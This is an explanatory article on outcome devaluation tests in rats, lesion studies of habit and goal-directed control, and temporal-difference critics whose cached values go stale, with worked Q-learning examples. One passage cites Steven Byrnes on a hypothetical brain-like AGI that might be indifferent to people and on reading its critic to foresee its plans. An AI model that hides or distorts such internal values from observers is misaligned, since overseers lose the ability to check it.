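# Outcome devaluation experiments and out-of-date values in learned critics

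## What the tests measure and how a stored value goes out of date

Outcome devaluation is a laboratory test of what keeps a learned action going. In a common version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, lets the rat eat the same pellets, and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. Once the rat refuses the pellets, the experimenter puts the lever back.

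The rat has now learned separately that pressing brings pellets and that pellets bring sickness. If it combines the two, it should press less. Bouton (2021) points out in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that a rat that presses as before is working for food it would reject if offered it. Rats do both, and since the early 1980s psychologists have studied which conditions lead to each behavior. Theorists of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn good choices from reward, later took up the same procedure. They use it to tell whether an agent looked up a stored estimate of how good an action is or worked out afresh what the action would lead to.

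### What an action can rest on

Lever pressing for food is instrumental, meaning the animal learns which of its actions brings an outcome. In Pavlovian training, a signal such as a tone comes before an outcome that arrives whatever the animal does. The animal begins to respond to the tone, for instance by going to where food appears, although this doesn't make the food arrive. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, call any outcome that makes an action more frequent a reinforcer, which includes a shock that increases escaping as well as food that increases pressing. Reinforcement learning represents the outcome with a number, the reward, that measures how good it is. The reward depends on the animal's state, since water is worth more to a thirsty rat than to one that has just drunk.

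Two early theories differed on what a rat learns from instrumental training. Edward Thorndike held that a reinforcer strengthens a link between a situation and a response, but is not itself part of what the animal learns. Such a rat would retain only that pressing has turned out well in this box. Edward Tolman held that animals learn something closer to a map, in which pressing leads to pellets. Only a rat that has learned this connection has a reason to stop pressing when pellets turn bad.

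*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) sets two conditions for a goal-directed action: it must reflect knowledge of what the action produces, and the animal must want that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is an action triggered by a situation. It persists even when the animal no longer wants the outcome or the outcome no longer depends on the action.

### Two tests, and why one is not enough

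Outcome devaluation makes a reward less wanted after training without changing the link between action and outcome. Experimenters can do this by pairing the reward with illness or by letting the animal eat its fill just before the test. With human subjects, they can announce that an outcome that used to earn money now loses it. Revaluation is the broader term for any change in an outcome's worth after training, up or down.

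Contingency degradation instead changes how much getting a pellet depends on pressing the lever, while leaving the pellets as attractive as ever. Typically the experimenter delivers free pellets often enough that the rat is as likely to get one without pressing as with it. The rat then has less reason to press, if it knows what pressing achieves.

A drop in responding after devaluation does not by itself show that an animal knows what its action does, because Pavlovian responses can drop too. A rat that runs to the food tray at the sound of a tone may well lose interest once the food has made it ill, even if it does not believe that running there produces anything. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that Pavlovian responses are often sensitive to devaluation but insensitive to changes in what the response brings about. Contingency degradation detects this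 case because it tests sensitivity to those changes. But it does not show that an animal takes the food's current value into account, since an animal could keep good track of whether pressing yields pellets without consulting its present appetite for them.

The devaluation test also needs two precautions. First, experimenters run it in extinction, meaning that the lever earns nothing during the test. If pressing still delivered pellets, even a rat that didn't know what the lever produced could learn to press less because the pellets made it feel sick. It would eventually behave like a rat that had worked out in advance that pressing would produce a food it no longer wanted. In extinction, the rat can't learn this during the test, so whatever it does must come from what it already knew. Second, experimenters include a control group. In the design that Bouton describes, control rats receive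 the same pellets and injections but on separate days, so they don't connect the pellets with sickness. Pressing tends to fall in any rat when it earns nothing, so experimenters compare the two groups to find the effect of devaluation.

A clear drop in pressing during a devaluation test is positive evidence that the animal used knowledge of the outcome. The absence of a drop is a null result, which is weaker evidence of a habit because it could have other causes. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that the animal may be confused or forgetful, or may have trouble combining what it believes about the outcome with what it wants. In those cases, a faulty goal-directed process produces behaviour that only looks like a habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, similarly complain that researchers have an agreed way to confirm goal-directed control but no comparable way to confirm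 a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that some human subjects who keep responding after a filling meal may still want the food, perhaps to eat later. Without an independent check that the outcome has lost its appeal for that individual, persistence is weak evidence of a habit.

### How a learned critic falls behind

The two tests classify behaviour but don't establish what goes on inside the animal. Reinforcement learning offers a specific proposal, based on value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from some point onward, including reward that arrives many steps later. A learned critic is the part of an agent that uses past reward to estimate how good a situation, an action or a thought is. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* describes a common arrangement in which an actor picks the action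 with the highest expected value and a critic compares the result with the expectation, then moves the expectation part of the way toward the result. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the best-known method of this family, the result is the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate of the next situation's value.

An estimate of this kind is a cached value. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe caching as associating an action or situation with a single number that summarises its long-run worth. In model-free choice, the agent looks up these numbers for the available actions and takes the action with the highest value. In model-based choice, the agent uses a world model, its learned knowledge of what leads to what, to predict each action's likely consequences and add up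 their current worth at the time of choice. Daw and colleagues identify habits with model-free choice and goal-directed actions with model-based choice. Dolan and Dayan treat the two methods as ends of a spectrum, which allows for methods in between.

Drummond and Niv illustrate the difference with someone who has moved house. This person can plan a route to the new address when paying full attention on the drive home from work, but may take the wrong turn toward the old one while chatting to a friend or listening to the radio.

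After the move, the driver's world model needed only one correction, the location of home, and every route the driver plans afterwards will take account of it. The cached values needed many corrections, because each junction on the old route has its own estimate, learned from hundreds of evenings that ended at the old home, and the move itself changed none of them. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, state that when one thing in the environment changes, a world model usually changes in one place, while cached values that depend on the long run need extensive relearning because many of them incorporate the fact that changed.

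The driver cannot simply adjust the old numbers on hearing the news, because a cached value is only a total. Drummond and Niv explain that an agent of this type never stored the breakdown, so it cannot remove the portion that a changed outcome contributed. Similarly, a shopper who kept only the total of a bill would not know how much to subtract on learning that one item should have been free. The agent has to go through the experience again and lower its estimate a little each time the result is worse than expected.

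A stale value is a cached value that no longer matches what the agent's current goals and knowledge imply. It can be too high or too low. In the first week after a driver moves house, the turn toward the old house still has a high value, while the turn toward the new one has a low value because it never used to lead anywhere the driver wanted to be. The learning worked properly in both cases, since the estimates were good summaries of the driver's past experience. If nothing else changes, they will adjust to fit the new address.

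Agents use stored values despite this lag because looking one up is quick, whereas searching through possible futures takes time and effort. Drummond and Niv add that a search can also give a wrong answer if it skips some of the possibilities.

A habit is a pattern of behaviour that the tests identify, and a cached value is one hypothesis about the mechanism behind it. Other mechanisms would also keep a rat pressing a lever for devalued pellets. One is Thorndike's link between situation and response, which involves no estimate of value. Another is a practised sequence of movements that runs as a single unit, a possibility that Balleine and Dezfouli take seriously. Failing the devaluation test therefore does not show that a critic in the rat's brain still assigns the lever a high value.

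### Behaviour, stored value and current goal

Three things about an agent can differ at the same moment: what it will do next, what its critic scores highly, and what it would pursue after considering the consequences. The driver example shows how they come to differ and how they come to agree again. Each row below is about the junction where the routes to the two houses split.

| Situation | What the driver does | What the critic scores highly | Where the driver would go after considering the consequences |
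|---|---|---|---|
| First week, listening to the radio | Takes the old turn | The old turn | The new house |
| First week, attending to the route | Takes the new turn | The old turn | The new house |
| A year later, listening to the radio | Takes the new turn | The new turn | The new house |

The attentive driver in the first week still has a stale value, but it doesn't show in the driver's behavior because planning overrides it. A rat that stops pressing after devaluation could be in the same condition, with a high stored value for the lever while another process controls its behavior. Passing the test shows that current knowledge controlled the action, but not that the critic's stored value has been updated. This reading assumes that planning leaves the stored values unchanged. Daw and colleagues build most of their model on this strict separation, but they grant that in a real brain the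 two systems also affect each other, particularly through learning.

A person's goals can change while the facts stay the same. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* considers a smoker who resolves to quit after a diagnosis of lung disease and then sees a cigarette packet. The smoker's cached values, built from years of smoking, still favour lighting up, but the considered goal is to abstain. The paper models the choice as a weighted average of the two valuations, so a shift in the weights alone may lead the smoker to resist on one occasion and give in on the next. An observer therefore could not conclude that the resolution was insincere because the smoker lit up, or that the urge to smoke had gone because the smoker refused.

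What an agent would pursue after considering the consequences depends on what it knows and wants, so this considered goal need not be correct or good. A driver who has misremembered a new address will head for the wrong street even after careful thought. The considered goal is also the hardest of the three to observe. Observers can watch behaviour directly, and they may be able to get a readout of a stored value, which is a measurement of a value signal inside the agent, by recording from a brain or inspecting a program. They cannot count on finding such a signal for the considered goal. The devaluation test is valuable largely because it provides indirect evidence of that goal, by changing what the agent should want and observing how it responds.

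Anyone trying to predict what a brain-like AGI will do would face the same problem. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical general AI that learns and decides by algorithms like those of the human brain. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that no one yet knows what reward function would keep such a system from being indifferent to people, so an observer might want to read its critic to see which plans score well before the system carries them out. In Byrnes's *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* (2024), the critic predicts valence, the brain's signal of whether to continue the current thought or drop it. The thought of an action alone can therefore score differently from the thought of that action together with its consequences.

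## Rats that keep working for food they no longer want

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) describes an experiment at the University of Cambridge in which hungry rats were trained to press a lever for one kind of food. The rats also received a second kind of food whether or not they pressed. After training, the experimenters gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. They then tested all the rats in extinction, meaning that pressing no longer produced food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

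Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, call this the first report of the effect. They add that the rats worked for sucrose pellets and developed an aversion to them only after several pairings with lithium chloride.

### Why the control rats also got sick

Lithium chloride had made the control rats sick too, and they had come to reject a different food. The other group's lower rate of pressing therefore can't be explained by weakness from the drug, or by sickness making the rats wary of anything the experimenters gave them.

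The free food also helped control for dislike of the box. A rat that has eaten pellets in a box may connect the box with pellets. If pellets later make it sick, it may dislike being in the box and do less of everything there, including pressing the lever, without knowing that pressing produced the pellets. In the first of the two 1981 experiments, the rats got the two foods on separate days, so they could have linked the lever sessions with the earned food alone. In the second, the two foods alternated strictly within each session, so both had much the same connection with the box, but only one depended on the lever. The rats with an aversion to the earned food still pressed less.

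Adams and Dickinson later checked whether the controls had a weaker aversion, using sessions in which pressing earned food again. They found the two aversions about equally strong.

A later experiment by Balleine and colleagues shows how much can depend on testing in extinction. Thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sucrose solution. After a single session with sucrose, eight rats immediately received lithium chloride, a drug that made them ill. Another eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day the experimenters tested the rats in extinction, counting responses while withholding the sucrose. The rats that had received the drug immediately performed the second action less than the other group, but performed the first action just as often.

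Two days later the experimenters let the actions earn sucrose again. Both groups began at similar rates, but the rats with the aversion quickly cut back on both actions. They could now learn from the deliveries, so anyone who saw only this session would have wrongly concluded that both actions had depended on the current value of sucrose from the start.

The rats may not have kept performing the first action in extinction out of habit. In a second experiment, rats performed it less if they had tasted the sucrose again between the illness and the test.

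### How training turns an action into a habit

In 1980, a year before the positive result, Adams published an experiment in which devaluing the food did not affect pressing in extinction. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, credit Adams with discovering that rats cut back on pressing for devalued food after moderate training but not after overtraining (training continued long after the animal has learned the response). Dickinson wrote in 1985 that the same simple activity could therefore be either an action or a habit, depending on the training.

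Researchers still use this contrast. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 report, mice pressed a lever for a flavored nutrition drink. Before each test, they spent 45 minutes drinking either the flavor they had earned or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavor, as expected of goal-directed animals.

Dickinson thought that rats become insensitive to devaluation because they stop experiencing a correlation between how much they press and how much food they get. Repetition itself, in his view, did not turn an action into a habit. Early in training, a rat presses a lot at some times and hardly at all at others, and it gets more food in the busy periods. After long practice, it presses at a steady rate and food arrives at a steady rate, so its recent experience contains little evidence that pressing more would bring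 more food.

An experimenter can weaken the correlation without long training by changing the rule for earning food. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so that, for example, one press in ten earns food on average. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Earlier presses earn nothing.

On a ratio schedule, the average wait for food is the number of presses required times the gap between presses. On an interval schedule, it is roughly the programmed interval plus one gap, because food that is ready stays available until the rat's next press.

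| Presses per minute | Average wait on a ratio schedule (one press in 10 pays) | Average wait on an interval schedule (food ready after 60 seconds on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 10 | 60 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 63 seconds |

A rat that doubles its pressing from 10 to 20 presses a minute halves its wait for food on the ratio schedule, but shortens it by only 3 seconds, from 66 to 63, on the interval schedule.

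If experiencing the link between effort and food keeps an action goal-directed, interval schedules, which keep the correlation between pressing and reward low, should produce habits more readily than ratio schedules. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that devaluation reduced pressing more after ratio training than after interval training. Even limited interval training favored insensitivity to devaluation.

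Interval schedules have since become a standard way to produce habits in the laboratory, but why they work is less settled. Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) write in *Bad habits–good goals*, a review of habit research and alcohol, that researchers do not understand the difference between schedules well. Besides the link between responding and reward, the review lists uncertainty about when the reward will be available and stress that the schedule may cause as possible explanations.

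### Long training that leaves rats goal-directed

Overtraining does not always produce a habit. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. One proposed reason is that their rats worked at more than one device for more than one reward, which may have kept them attentive to what each action produced.

In *Choice and contingency in the development of behavioral autonomy during instrumental conditioning*, Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) tested this idea. One group of rats could choose between two actions that earned different foods. A comparison group also got two foods but earned only one of them. After training, only the rats with a choice were sensitive to devaluation, so exposure to two foods was not enough. They concluded that the choice itself preserved sensitivity. This fits the correlation account, because a rat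 that moves back and forth between two levers keeps varying its rate on each. But only the rats with a choice earned both foods, and rats may treat food they have earned differently from food they have not.

*Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) reports an experiment in which rats earned different foods from two levers but could not choose between them, because only one lever was present at a time. Both levers delivered food on a 90-second interval schedule for some rats and a 15-second one for others. After extensive training, rats on the 90-second schedule were still sensitive to devaluation and rats on the 15-second schedule were not. Rats therefore do not need a free choice between levers to remain sensitive to devaluation.

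The result is hard to explain by the correlation between effort and food alone. By the same arithmetic as in the table, going from 10 to 20 presses a minute shortens the wait by about 14 percent on a 15-second schedule and by about 3 percent on a 90-second one. The rats that became insensitive therefore had, if anything, the better opportunity to learn that their effort mattered. But they had also received many more rewards, a confound the experimenters recognized, and the number of rewards could have mattered more than their rate.

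Ratio schedules can keep rats goal-directed for a very long time. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes 44 rats that pressed for alcohol, with about one press in three delivering it. The experimenters tested them after 50 sessions and again after at least 100. Both times, rats pressed less after access to alcohol than after access to sucrose, and the effect did not shrink reliably with training. Individual rats varied a good deal, with some becoming less sensitive over time and others more so. Alcohol may also slow rats by sedating them, so a drop in pressing is less clear evidence of reduced wanting here than in a test with food.

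Other rats become insensitive to devaluation sooner than the standard account suggests. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained separate groups for 2, 8 or 16 days on a 60-second interval schedule. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the 8-day group. The 16-day result looks like an ordinary habit, but the 2-day rats had too little practice for that explanation to fit well. They may not yet have learned exactly what the lever produced. Tests after only 2 and 16 days would have shown no change and missed the goal-directed stage in between.

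A clear signal at the start of each trial can also make rats insensitive to devaluation within days. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the lever slid into the box whenever a trial began. The 13 rats were sensitive after one session of this training and insensitive after six.

Bouton proposes that as cues come to predict a reward well, an animal pays less attention to the behavior that earns it, and the behavior can then become habitual. An uncertain reward keeps the animal's attention on what it is doing and prevents the habit. This would explain why rats become insensitive to devaluation so quickly when a lever's arrival reliably signals food. It also suggests that extended practice matters mainly because it usually makes rewards predictable. If so, the number of training sessions would be a poor guide to whether a rat has formed a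 habit.

### Damage that prevents a habit

The training experiments show that an animal can move from one kind of control to the other, but not what happens to its knowledge of the outcome. The rat may no longer know that pressing the lever produces pellets, or it may still know this while something else determines whether it presses. Experimenters have investigated this by damaging small areas of the brain.

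Experimenters at Cardiff University reported the best-known result of this kind in 2003. They used a toxin to damage part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain. Some rats had damage to the upper part, the prelimbic cortex, and others to the infralimbic cortex just below it. Control rats had similar surgery without the toxin. After checking the damage under a microscope, they had usable results from ten prelimbic rats, seven infralimbic rats and ten controls.

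Each rat then learned to press one lever for pellets in one box and a different lever for sucrose in another. By the end of training, each rat had earned about 500 rewards from one lever and 50 from the other. To devalue a reward, the experimenters let the rat eat as much of it as it wanted for an hour before an extinction test. A full rat tends to press less for any food, so they also tested each rat after it had filled up on the other reward and compared the two results.

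| Group | Lever that had earned 50 rewards | Lever that had earned about 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Control rats | Less pressing when the reward was devalued | No reliable difference |
| Prelimbic damage | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Infralimbic damage | Less pressing when the reward was devalued | Less pressing when the reward was devalued |

The control rats shifted from goal-directed to habitual pressing with training, as usual. Rats without a working prelimbic cortex behaved habitually even on the lever they had barely practiced, and rats without a working infralimbic cortex remained goal-directed even on the lever they had practiced most. All three groups had learned to press at similar rates, so the damage had not simply made some rats slower or more active than others.

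The rats collected food by putting their heads into a tray, and in every group they did this less often when the food was devalued. They also rejected that food when the experimenters offered it after the test. These results rule out the weak devaluation that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect in some human experiments. The overtrained control rats had lost interest in the food, yet devaluation did not change how much they pressed the lever that used to deliver it.

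The experiment is less informative about overtraining. The heavily practiced lever delivered rewards on an interval schedule for 15 sessions before switching to a ratio schedule, while the lightly practiced lever was always on a ratio schedule. The control rats' habit could have come from the number of rewards, the interval schedule or both. The comparison between groups avoids this problem because all three groups had the same training.

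A similar division exists in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives input from the cortex and helps to select actions. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the outer upper part of the striatum, called the dorsolateral striatum, in some rats and left it intact in controls. They trained both groups to press for sucrose on interval schedules, then gave some rats in each group lithium chloride to put them off sucrose and the others harmless saline. Control rats pressed as much after lithium chloride as after saline, but rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less after lithium chloride than after saline. The two groups had cut their sucrose consumption by similar amounts, so a stronger aversion does not explain why the damaged rats pressed less.

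In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues included rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, which lies closer to the midline. These rats kept pressing for the devalued sucrose, so the effect was specific to dorsolateral damage. The dorsomedial striatum seems to support goal-directed control. Giannone and colleagues report that habits emerge faster when experimenters inactivate this region.

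The dorsolateral part also appears to depend on dopamine, a chemical messenger that certain midbrain cells release into the striatum. *Lesion to the nigrostriatal dopamine system disrupts stimulus-response habit formation* reports that overtrained control rats pressed regardless of devaluation, while damage to this dopamine supply interfered with the formation of such habits.

In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, Abiero, Gladding and colleagues (2025) injected a bacterial toxin that inflames the dorsomedial striatum without destroying its nerve cells. They then trained 41 rats for eight days on a single lever with an interval schedule, which normally produces a habit. The 18 control rats were insensitive to devaluation, as expected. Surprisingly, the 23 rats with inflammation pressed less for devalued sucrose.

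People with compulsive disorders often have inflammation in the striatum, and many researchers attribute compulsions to excessive habit. Abiero and colleagues suggest that some compulsive behavior may be excessively goal-directed instead. The difference between their two groups was statistically modest, and a change in motivation may have contributed to it, because the rats with inflammation also worked harder for sucrose in a separate test. Abiero and colleagues also note that researchers have more recently questioned how separate the brain's circuits for habits and goals are.

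### Whether the knowledge survives underneath

After the same interval training, control rats were insensitive to devaluation, but the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed the lever less when the sucrose was devalued. The training therefore did not prevent rats from learning what the lever did. Yin and colleagues infer that when the habit system is disabled, control reverts to the system that guides goal-directed actions. On this reading, an intact rat also learns that pressing brings sucrose, but the habit stops that knowledge from affecting its behavior.

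The lesion experiments do not quite establish that an intact rat still has the older knowledge once its habit has formed. Both laboratories damaged the rats' brains before training, so the damaged rats may never have formed a habit. The Cardiff experimenters leaned toward the view that the knowledge survives, because rats with either kind of damage learned to press equally fast, but they acknowledged that their experiment had not tested this directly.

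Experiments that temporarily switch off a brain area give some idea of the timing. *Coordination des actions et des habitudes*, a French research project on rats, found that the prelimbic cortex is crucial for acquiring goal-directed responding, but only for a limited period. It also found that goal-directed and habitual control can compete early in training. If so, a habit could begin to influence behavior before goal-directed learning fades.

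Better evidence that the knowledge survives comes from intact rats that had already formed habits. Bouton reviews experiments in which rats practiced until devaluation no longer affected their lever pressing. Moving the rats to a different box or giving them an unexpected reward could make their pressing sensitive to devaluation again. Neither change taught the rats anything new about what the lever produced, so they must still have had the knowledge they acquired early in training.

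Bouton compares this with what happens when a response stops earning food. The rat gradually stops responding, but the response often comes back if the experimenter moves the rat to a box with a different smell, appearance and floor. The original learning was intact, and the rat had learned to hold the response back in the first box. Bouton proposes that habit learning likewise inhibits goal-directed control without erasing it, and that the inhibition is tied to the place where the habit formed.

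The same rat may press for pellets it now rejects in the box where it practiced and hold back in another, although its training and its aversion are the same in both. Testing it in only one box would not fully show what it knows.

Where the devaluation happens may matter too. In one set of experiments in *Coordination des actions et des habitudes*, rats were not sensitive to devaluation carried out outside the training box. This cannot be a general rule, since the Cardiff rats ate their fill in their home cages and still pressed less on the lightly practiced lever. But it is another way a rat can keep pressing for food it now rejects without having formed a habit.

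## A temporal-difference critic put through the devaluation test

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it rejects behaves much like a temporal-difference learner. The temporal-difference learning rule is simple, and short enough to work through by hand.

### The rule and its alternative

The critic in this example stores one number for each action in each situation. The usual notation is Q(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the action. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action. After acting, the agent revises the number in two steps, which Carvalho and colleagues set out for a standard algorithm called Q-learning:

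δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × δ

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation that followed, a′ is any action available there, and "max" is the highest of those actions' values. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less with each step of delay. The prediction error δ (delta) is how much better or worse the result was than the old estimate. The learning rate α (alpha) is the fraction of that error the agent corrects in one update.

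A model-based agent stores two other things: the probability P(o | a) that outcome o will follow action a, and the current worth w(o) of each outcome. It multiplies them when it has to choose:

value of a = γ × Σ P(o | a) × w(o)

Σ sums over all the outcomes that might follow the action. The discount appears once because the outcome in this example comes one step later.

Suppose pressing a lever always delivers a pellet, which the rat then eats. The pellet is worth 1, the discount is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1. After long training, the errors have shrunk to zero, and the critic values eating at 1 and pressing at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The model-based calculation also gives 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 for pressing, so nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them press.

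If the pellet's worth drops to 0, the model-based value of pressing immediately becomes 0.9 × 1 × 0 = 0, while the stored value is still 0.9.

### Why the stored number stays where it is

Nothing in the update rule records what kind of food the rat earned. A rat that got pellets from one lever and equally good sucrose from another would store 0.9 for both. When the pellets turned bad, the numbers would give no clue as to which one should fall. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe such values as free of any content except value. (The successor representation, which stores predicted situations apart from their rewards, is a partial way out.)

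When the rat is made ill in its home cage, the critic may well learn that eating pellets is now bad, and Daw and colleagues allow for this in their model. But the rule changes the value of pressing the lever only after a press, because the update depends on what the press led to. The low value of eating therefore can't reduce the value of pressing until the rat presses again.

The rule also predicts what happens during an extinction test, when each press leads to an empty tray. If the empty tray has a value of 0, the first error is −0.9 and the press value drops to 0.81, then to 0.73 after the next press. The same thing happens in a control rat that still likes pellets. If both rats relied on cached values, they would therefore start the test at 0.9 and slow down together, which is the pattern experimenters see after overtraining. If both were model-based, the rat with devalued pellets would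 start at 0 and the control rat at 0.9.

### Values further from the food lag longer

If instead the lever works again and the rat earns and eats a worthless pellet on every trial, the critic updates the value of the press before the value of the meal within each trial.

On trial 1 the press value doesn't change. The critic compares the press value, 0.9, with 0.9 times the value of eating, which is still 1, so the error is zero. The rat eats only after this update, and the value of eating then falls to 0.9. On trial 2 the press leads to eating, which is now worth less, so the press value falls to 0.891.

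After n trials the value of eating is 0.9ⁿ, and the value of pressing is 0.9 × 0.9ⁿ × (1 + n/9).

| Trials with the worthless pellet | Value of eating | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The value of eating falls below half its starting level on trial 7, and the value of pressing on trial 17. If the example included an earlier action, such as walking to the lever, its value would start at 0.81 and fall below half of that on trial 27. Each extra step adds about ten trials because each earlier action's value is updated from the estimate for the next action, which is also out of date.

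If the rat had already learned in its home cage that eating pellets is worth 0, the critic would update the value of the press toward 0 from the first trial, and that value would fall to half its starting level on trial 7 instead of trial 17.

The lag also depends on the learning rate. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* models people's choices in a four-option game using a rule that replaces the chosen option's old value with the latest reward, equivalent to a learning rate of 1. At that rate, the rat's press value would reach 0 on trial 2. The value would still be 0.9 at the start of an extinction test, because even the fastest learner of this type has to experience the new result before updating.

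### Two controllers and the more certain one in charge

Cached values can't fully explain the behavior, because moderately trained rats do press less in extinction after devaluation. Daw and colleagues therefore gave their simulated rat two controllers that learn side by side. One caches values, and the other makes model-based choices by searching a tree of possible futures.

Each controller estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is. For each action, the simulated rat adopts the more certain controller's estimate, even if it is the lower of the two, and then tends to choose actions with higher values. Uncertainty here means ignorance of an action's value, so the rat can know a lever's value exactly even if the lever delivers a reward only half the time.

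The two controllers are uncertain for different reasons. The tree search has to learn what leads to what, and the search itself introduces errors, for instance by skipping branches. Daw and colleagues represent those errors as noise that builds up with every step searched. The cache adds no such noise because it only looks up a number. But it learns less from the same experience, because information about the food passes back one action at a time, as in the table above. Both controllers also allow for changes in the world, so old experience gradually loses its relevance and neither controller ever becomes completely certain.

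Early in training, the rat has little experience, so the tree search is more certain than the cache and the rat responds to devaluation. The cache becomes more certain with more training. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, and the noise of the longer search eventually makes the tree search less certain than the cache, so the simulated rat becomes insensitive to devaluation. Putting its head into the food tray is one step from the food, so the tree search remains more certain and the rat remains sensitive.

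The simulation also included a rat with two actions that earned two different foods. This rat had less experience with each action, so its cached values never became as reliable as planning, even for the lever. This fits Colwill and Rescorla's report that rats working for more than one reward stayed goal-directed after extensive training.

Values several steps before the food take the longest to correct. On this theory, cached values are also most likely to control the actions taken at those steps, so they would have the most influence where they are most out of date.

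The evidence for the effect of distance is weaker than the evidence for the effect of training. Daw and colleagues rely partly on the Cardiff rats, which visited the food tray less after devaluation even when overtrained, but they note that the effect in the data they used was significant only when they pooled the control and damaged groups. Visiting the tray could also be a Pavlovian response, which would make its sensitivity to devaluation unsurprising. The experiment with two actions in sequence, in which devaluation at first reduced only the action nearer the sucrose, also supports an effect of distance. The theory does not explain why interval schedules produce habits more readily than ratio schedules, because the simulated task is a series of separate trials with neither kind of schedule.

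It is also unclear what in the brain would compare the two uncertainties. Daw and colleagues suggested the infralimbic cortex as one candidate. Balleine and Dezfouli wrote in 2019 that nobody knew whether such an arbitrator exists. They pointed out that it may not be needed, since a habitual action could be over before planning has begun.

The two controllers can also work together. Daw and colleagues point out that a planner can search a few steps ahead and use a cached value for everything beyond. If such a planner starts across the box from the lever, searches only as far as reaching it, and then looks up the value of pressing, it gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though it has the information that pellets are worthless. If it searches as far as the meal, it gets 0. A choice can therefore involve planning and still use an out-of-date value.

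### A test that is hard for cached values

In *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (2012), Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine used an experiment on contingency to question whether habits are cached values at all. In the experiment, 32 rats pressed a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, with half earning 120 deliveries and half earning 360. A devaluation test in extinction gave the usual result: only the 120-delivery group pressed less after filling up on sucrose.

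After retraining the rats for one session, the experimenters changed the rule for some of them. Sucrose now arrived every ten seconds without a press, and each press delayed it by ten seconds. Control rats received sucrose at the same times whether or not they pressed. Moderately trained rats learned to press less under the new rule, but overtrained rats pressed as much as their controls.

A critic should have helped the overtrained rats learn to press less. Unlike rats in extinction, they still received sucrose during this test, so they had plenty of feedback. Sucrose arrived when they paused, and each press delayed it, producing a negative error. At the learning rate in the worked example, the stored value of an unrewarded press would fall by half within seven presses.

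One defense is that long, uneventful training slows the critic's learning. Dezfouli and Balleine reply that slow learning can't explain the devaluation result, because a rat tested in extinction gets no feedback about the food's new worth and couldn't learn it at any speed. Slow learning therefore doesn't explain both results by itself, but a defender could still attribute the devaluation result to caching and the other result to slow learning.

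A finding reported by Balleine and Dezfouli looks more damaging to the defense. When a press delivers the devalued food, overtrained rats stop about as quickly as moderately trained ones. If their critic had almost stopped learning, they should take longer. However, rats with damage to the brain network for goal-directed action keep pressing even when they receive the devalued food, so the quick adjustment may come from planning rather than from the critic. The evidence counts against the simplest cached-value account but does not rule out a version with slowed learning.

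### Habits as repetition without value

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, propose that habits involve no estimate of reward. The habit system strengthens whatever the animal often does in a given situation, regardless of the result. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, use an equation of this kind. When a person performs the action in its usual setting, habit strength H changes as follows:

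new H = H − d × H + g × (1 − H)

H runs from 0 to 1, g is the gain from one repetition and d is the decay. When the person doesn't perform the action, only the decay applies. Unlike the TD rule, the equation has no term for reward.

The two rules make different predictions when a rat keeps earning worthless pellets. With g = 0.1 and d = 0.01, a well-practiced action has a strength of about 0.91. The cached value of pressing falls below half by trial 17, but habit strength stays at about 0.91 as long as the rat keeps pressing, so something other than the habit has to make it stop.

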